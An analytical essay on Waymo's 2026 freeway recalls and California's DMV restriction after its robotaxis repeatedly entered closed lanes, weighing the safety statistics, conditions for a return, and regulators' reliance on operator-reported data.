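The June recall covered all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. According to the updated notice, which NHTSA published in July, new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the vehicle if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep vehicles out of planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help any vehicle that entered one.

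Accounts differ on when the vehicles returned to the freeway. Waymo reported in its notice that it began installing the remedy on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless-capable vehicle by 29 June. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Both could be right if the vehicles first drove without passengers, though this appears in neither source. The notice is better evidence for when driving resumed, because Waymo had a legal duty to keep it accurate.

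Closed lanes became a problem again in the autumn. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the documents for Waymo's November recall list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed freeway lanes.

The DMV cited an event on a different date. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The simplest explanation is that these three belong to the eight incidents and that another three vehicles made the same kind of mistake four days later. One of the dates may also be wrong, since both accounts involve three vehicles.

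On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Video of the encounter spread widely.

The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the system detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open road with no cones or signs, so the remedy may have left the same weakness there.

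On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. The public learned of the order on 17 November. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway operations in its other markets, which the DMV had no power to require. Surface-street service continued everywhere. Freeway testing would continue with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

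Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it had no permanent remedy and was keeping the vehicles off freeways. A separate recall filed the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November. Only the freeway fault led to a restriction on the whole fleet, although it had not caused a collision. This makes sense if a regulator is judging future risk, because Waymo had a remedy in place for the traffic-control fault but had found none that worked for the freeway fault.

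### Recurrence after a fix

The DMV bases its case mainly on repeated incidents. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo's own notices contain a longer record.

| Events | Waymo's response | Next events listed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Freeway restrictions and better awareness of closures | 18 May |
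| 7 in the Bay Area, 18 May | Freeway pause, then new software in June | From 1 October |
| 8 between 1 October and 6 November | Software update on 6 November | 9 November |

These events did not all have the same cause. Missing a closure sign on a ramp is a different failure from driving between cones, and the April measures may have worked well against missed signs but done nothing about driving between cones. Still, each time, Waymo returned vehicles to the freeway, or left them there, believing it had reduced the danger enough, and more vehicles then entered closed lanes. The events are therefore evidence about how Waymo judges its own fixes as well as about its software.

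The counts alone can't show whether the June remedy helped. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the fleet drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds, but if vehicles met fewer closures, the rate per closure may have risen. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, or the number of closures its vehicles met and handled correctly. The later events show that the June software did not solve the problem, but it may still have made entries rarer.

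Twelve of the 13 spring events also took place on two days. All the vehicles run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next, whereas a human driver who misreads a line of cones usually does so alone. If the seven vehicles on 18 May entered at the same place and some minutes apart, an automatic rule that closed the stretch to the fleet after the first entry could have kept the other six out. The number of vehicles that follow the first into a closure would be a useful indicator of how quickly an operator reacts.

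### How much "no collisions" proves

Waymo responded in a statement to ABC News that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and cited its low crash rate compared with human drivers.

No collision occurred in the 24 events, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about one collision in eight events. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because several vehicles probably entered the same closure on the same night, when the workers were in the same places. The true risk is probably far lower than one in eight, though the record doesn't establish this. Much of a closed lane is empty at any moment, and the vehicle can still brake for a worker it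 detects.

The imminent-hazard test depends on this unknown number. If the vehicles had kept driving during another investigation as long as the 37-day spring pause, about 10 more events would have occurred at the autumn rate of nearly two a week. The table shows the chance of at least one severe injury in those 37 days for three assumed levels of risk.

| Chance of a severe injury per event | Chance of at least one in 10 events |
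|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% |

The DMV's rules don't attach a number to "substantial likelihood", and the DMV has not published an estimate. Few people would call 1% substantial, and most would probably accept 40%. The DMV's statement refers instead to "recurring incursions", which bear on how many more events to expect, and to the workers, vehicles and equipment present, which bear on how bad the result could be. That is a reasonable way to decide within days, but outsiders can't tell from it how strong the evidence has to be.

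The restriction also has drawbacks. Passengers who would have taken the freeway may now take a longer route through city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions, or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's freeway driving is otherwise much safer than a human's, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's published comparisons cover only surface streets, so they can't show whether this is the case.

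On the public evidence, the DMV had good grounds for a pause. It had seen a dangerous behaviour return after a remedy, and nobody could yet explain why. The limit it chose matched the problem and left the rest of the service running. The argument for keeping the restriction weakens with time, because the test is meant to cover the period before an investigation is complete.

### A good average with a dangerous exception

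Even if the crash figures covered freeways, they could stay excellent while the vehicles kept entering closed lanes, because rare situations have very little effect on an average over all driving.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year, and has serious-injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. It would have about 2.3 such crashes a year, while human drivers would have about 45 over the same distance. Now suppose that the fleet's vehicles enter closed freeway lanes a total of twice a week, and that one entry in 200 seriously injures somebody. That would add about 0.5 crashes a year, and the fleet would have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 95% fewer before.

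Driving into closed work zones could be a large part of the danger that Waymo's fleet poses to road workers, who gain little from the vehicles' careful driving at city junctions. A better measure of their risk would be the number of wrongful entries per 1,000 closures the fleet meets, compared with the rate for human drivers, who also drive into work zones. Nobody has published either number for the places where Waymo operates.

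The average safety record is relevant to whether robotaxis should exist, but much less relevant to whether an operator should correct a known fault before using the affected feature again. If the service prevents 40 serious crashes a year and this fault causes one every two years, banning the whole service because of the fault would cause more serious crashes than it prevented. California could instead remove the freeway driving and keep the surface-street driving, which accounts for all of the demonstrated benefit.

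Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that people expect more of a robot than of a person, and that automated vehicles would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for the service to expand. This is another reason for caution about relying on the average, but it is a judgement about public acceptance and doesn't show that a less demanding standard would be unsafe.

### What would justify a return

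According to ABC News, the DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo has shown that its vehicles reliably recognise and safely respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. The department has not announced a timetable or a numerical standard that Waymo must meet.

Evidence from the road could take a long time to collect. In an invented example, Waymo's fleet met 2,000 freeway closures a week in October and wrongly entered one in 1,000. To show that new software had reduced the rate to below one in 10,000, the company's cars would need to meet about 30,000 closures without entering any. The full fleet would meet that many in 15 weeks, but it can't drive on freeways. A test fleet a tenth of the size, with specialists on board, would take nearly three years.

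The specialists also complicate the count because they should take over before the vehicle passes the cones, so a wrong decision would end in a takeover and no entry. Waymo would have to replay each takeover in simulation to see whether the vehicle would have entered. It is also unclear whether California's rules require a company to report such a takeover, since software that misreads a row of cones has not malfunctioned in the narrow sense.

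Waymo can gather evidence faster by staging closures on a test track, with police cars, missing signs and varied cone spacing, and by replaying every closure its vehicles have recorded. Both methods mainly test arrangements that engineers have thought of. The DMV can limit hours as well as roads, so it could also let Waymo return to freeways in steps, starting at times when few closures are planned, and require it to report every closure its vehicles meet. This would provide the missing exposure data at lower risk, but it wouldn't cover emergency closures.

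A sensible agreement would also state in advance what happens after the next entry. After the failures of April, May and November, a single entry under the new software would be a strong reason to stop the affected driving at once and trace the cause before debating rates, even though it would not prove that the software was worse than a human driver.

### When the operator holds the evidence

Regulators depend on companies to report what happened, especially for precursors. A crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, a police report and someone with a reason to complain, but if a robotaxi drives through an empty closed lane at night, the only full record may be its own log.

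In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority said that it had learned of many stalled robotaxis from emergency calls, and that these were probably a fraction of the total. Most of the reported stalls happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a parked robotaxi.

Cruise's October 2023 crash showed that a company may not give a full account of even a serious crash. Another driver was largely to blame for the first impact with the pedestrian, but Cruise's vehicle then dragged her while trying to pull over. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV acted against Cruise's permits after claims that the company had paused its video before the part that showed the dragging.

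Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full recording but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Even by this account, Cruise left regulators to notice the most important fact themselves. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

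Regulators can rely less on a company's summary by demanding the underlying data. California's immobilization form includes specific questions, such as whether the vehicle blocked an ambulance, so a company can't omit an unfavorable fact without giving a false answer. Raw video is better still, provided the regulator receives a copy rather than having to watch it on the company's screen. Investigators can also check the company's list against police notices and reports from road crews. If crews report ten entries into closed lanes and the company has a record of only six, its monitoring probably also misses a large share of the entries nobody reports.

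Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about its vehicles or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These penalties deter deliberate concealment, but they are less effective against a company that never looks for an event or defines it so narrowly that few cases qualify.

Waymo was more candid with regulators in 2026 than Cruise had been. Its own notices to NHTSA disclosed the Phoenix events and the three on 9 November, which strengthen the case against it. But a company that sees honest reports lead to bans may be tempted to search its logs less thoroughly. Aviation reduced a similar temptation by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect their reports. California's DMV both receives the reports and imposes the restrictions. It could still encourage candour by being more lenient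 about events that a company finds and reports promptly than about those first revealed by a police officer or a passing driver's video.
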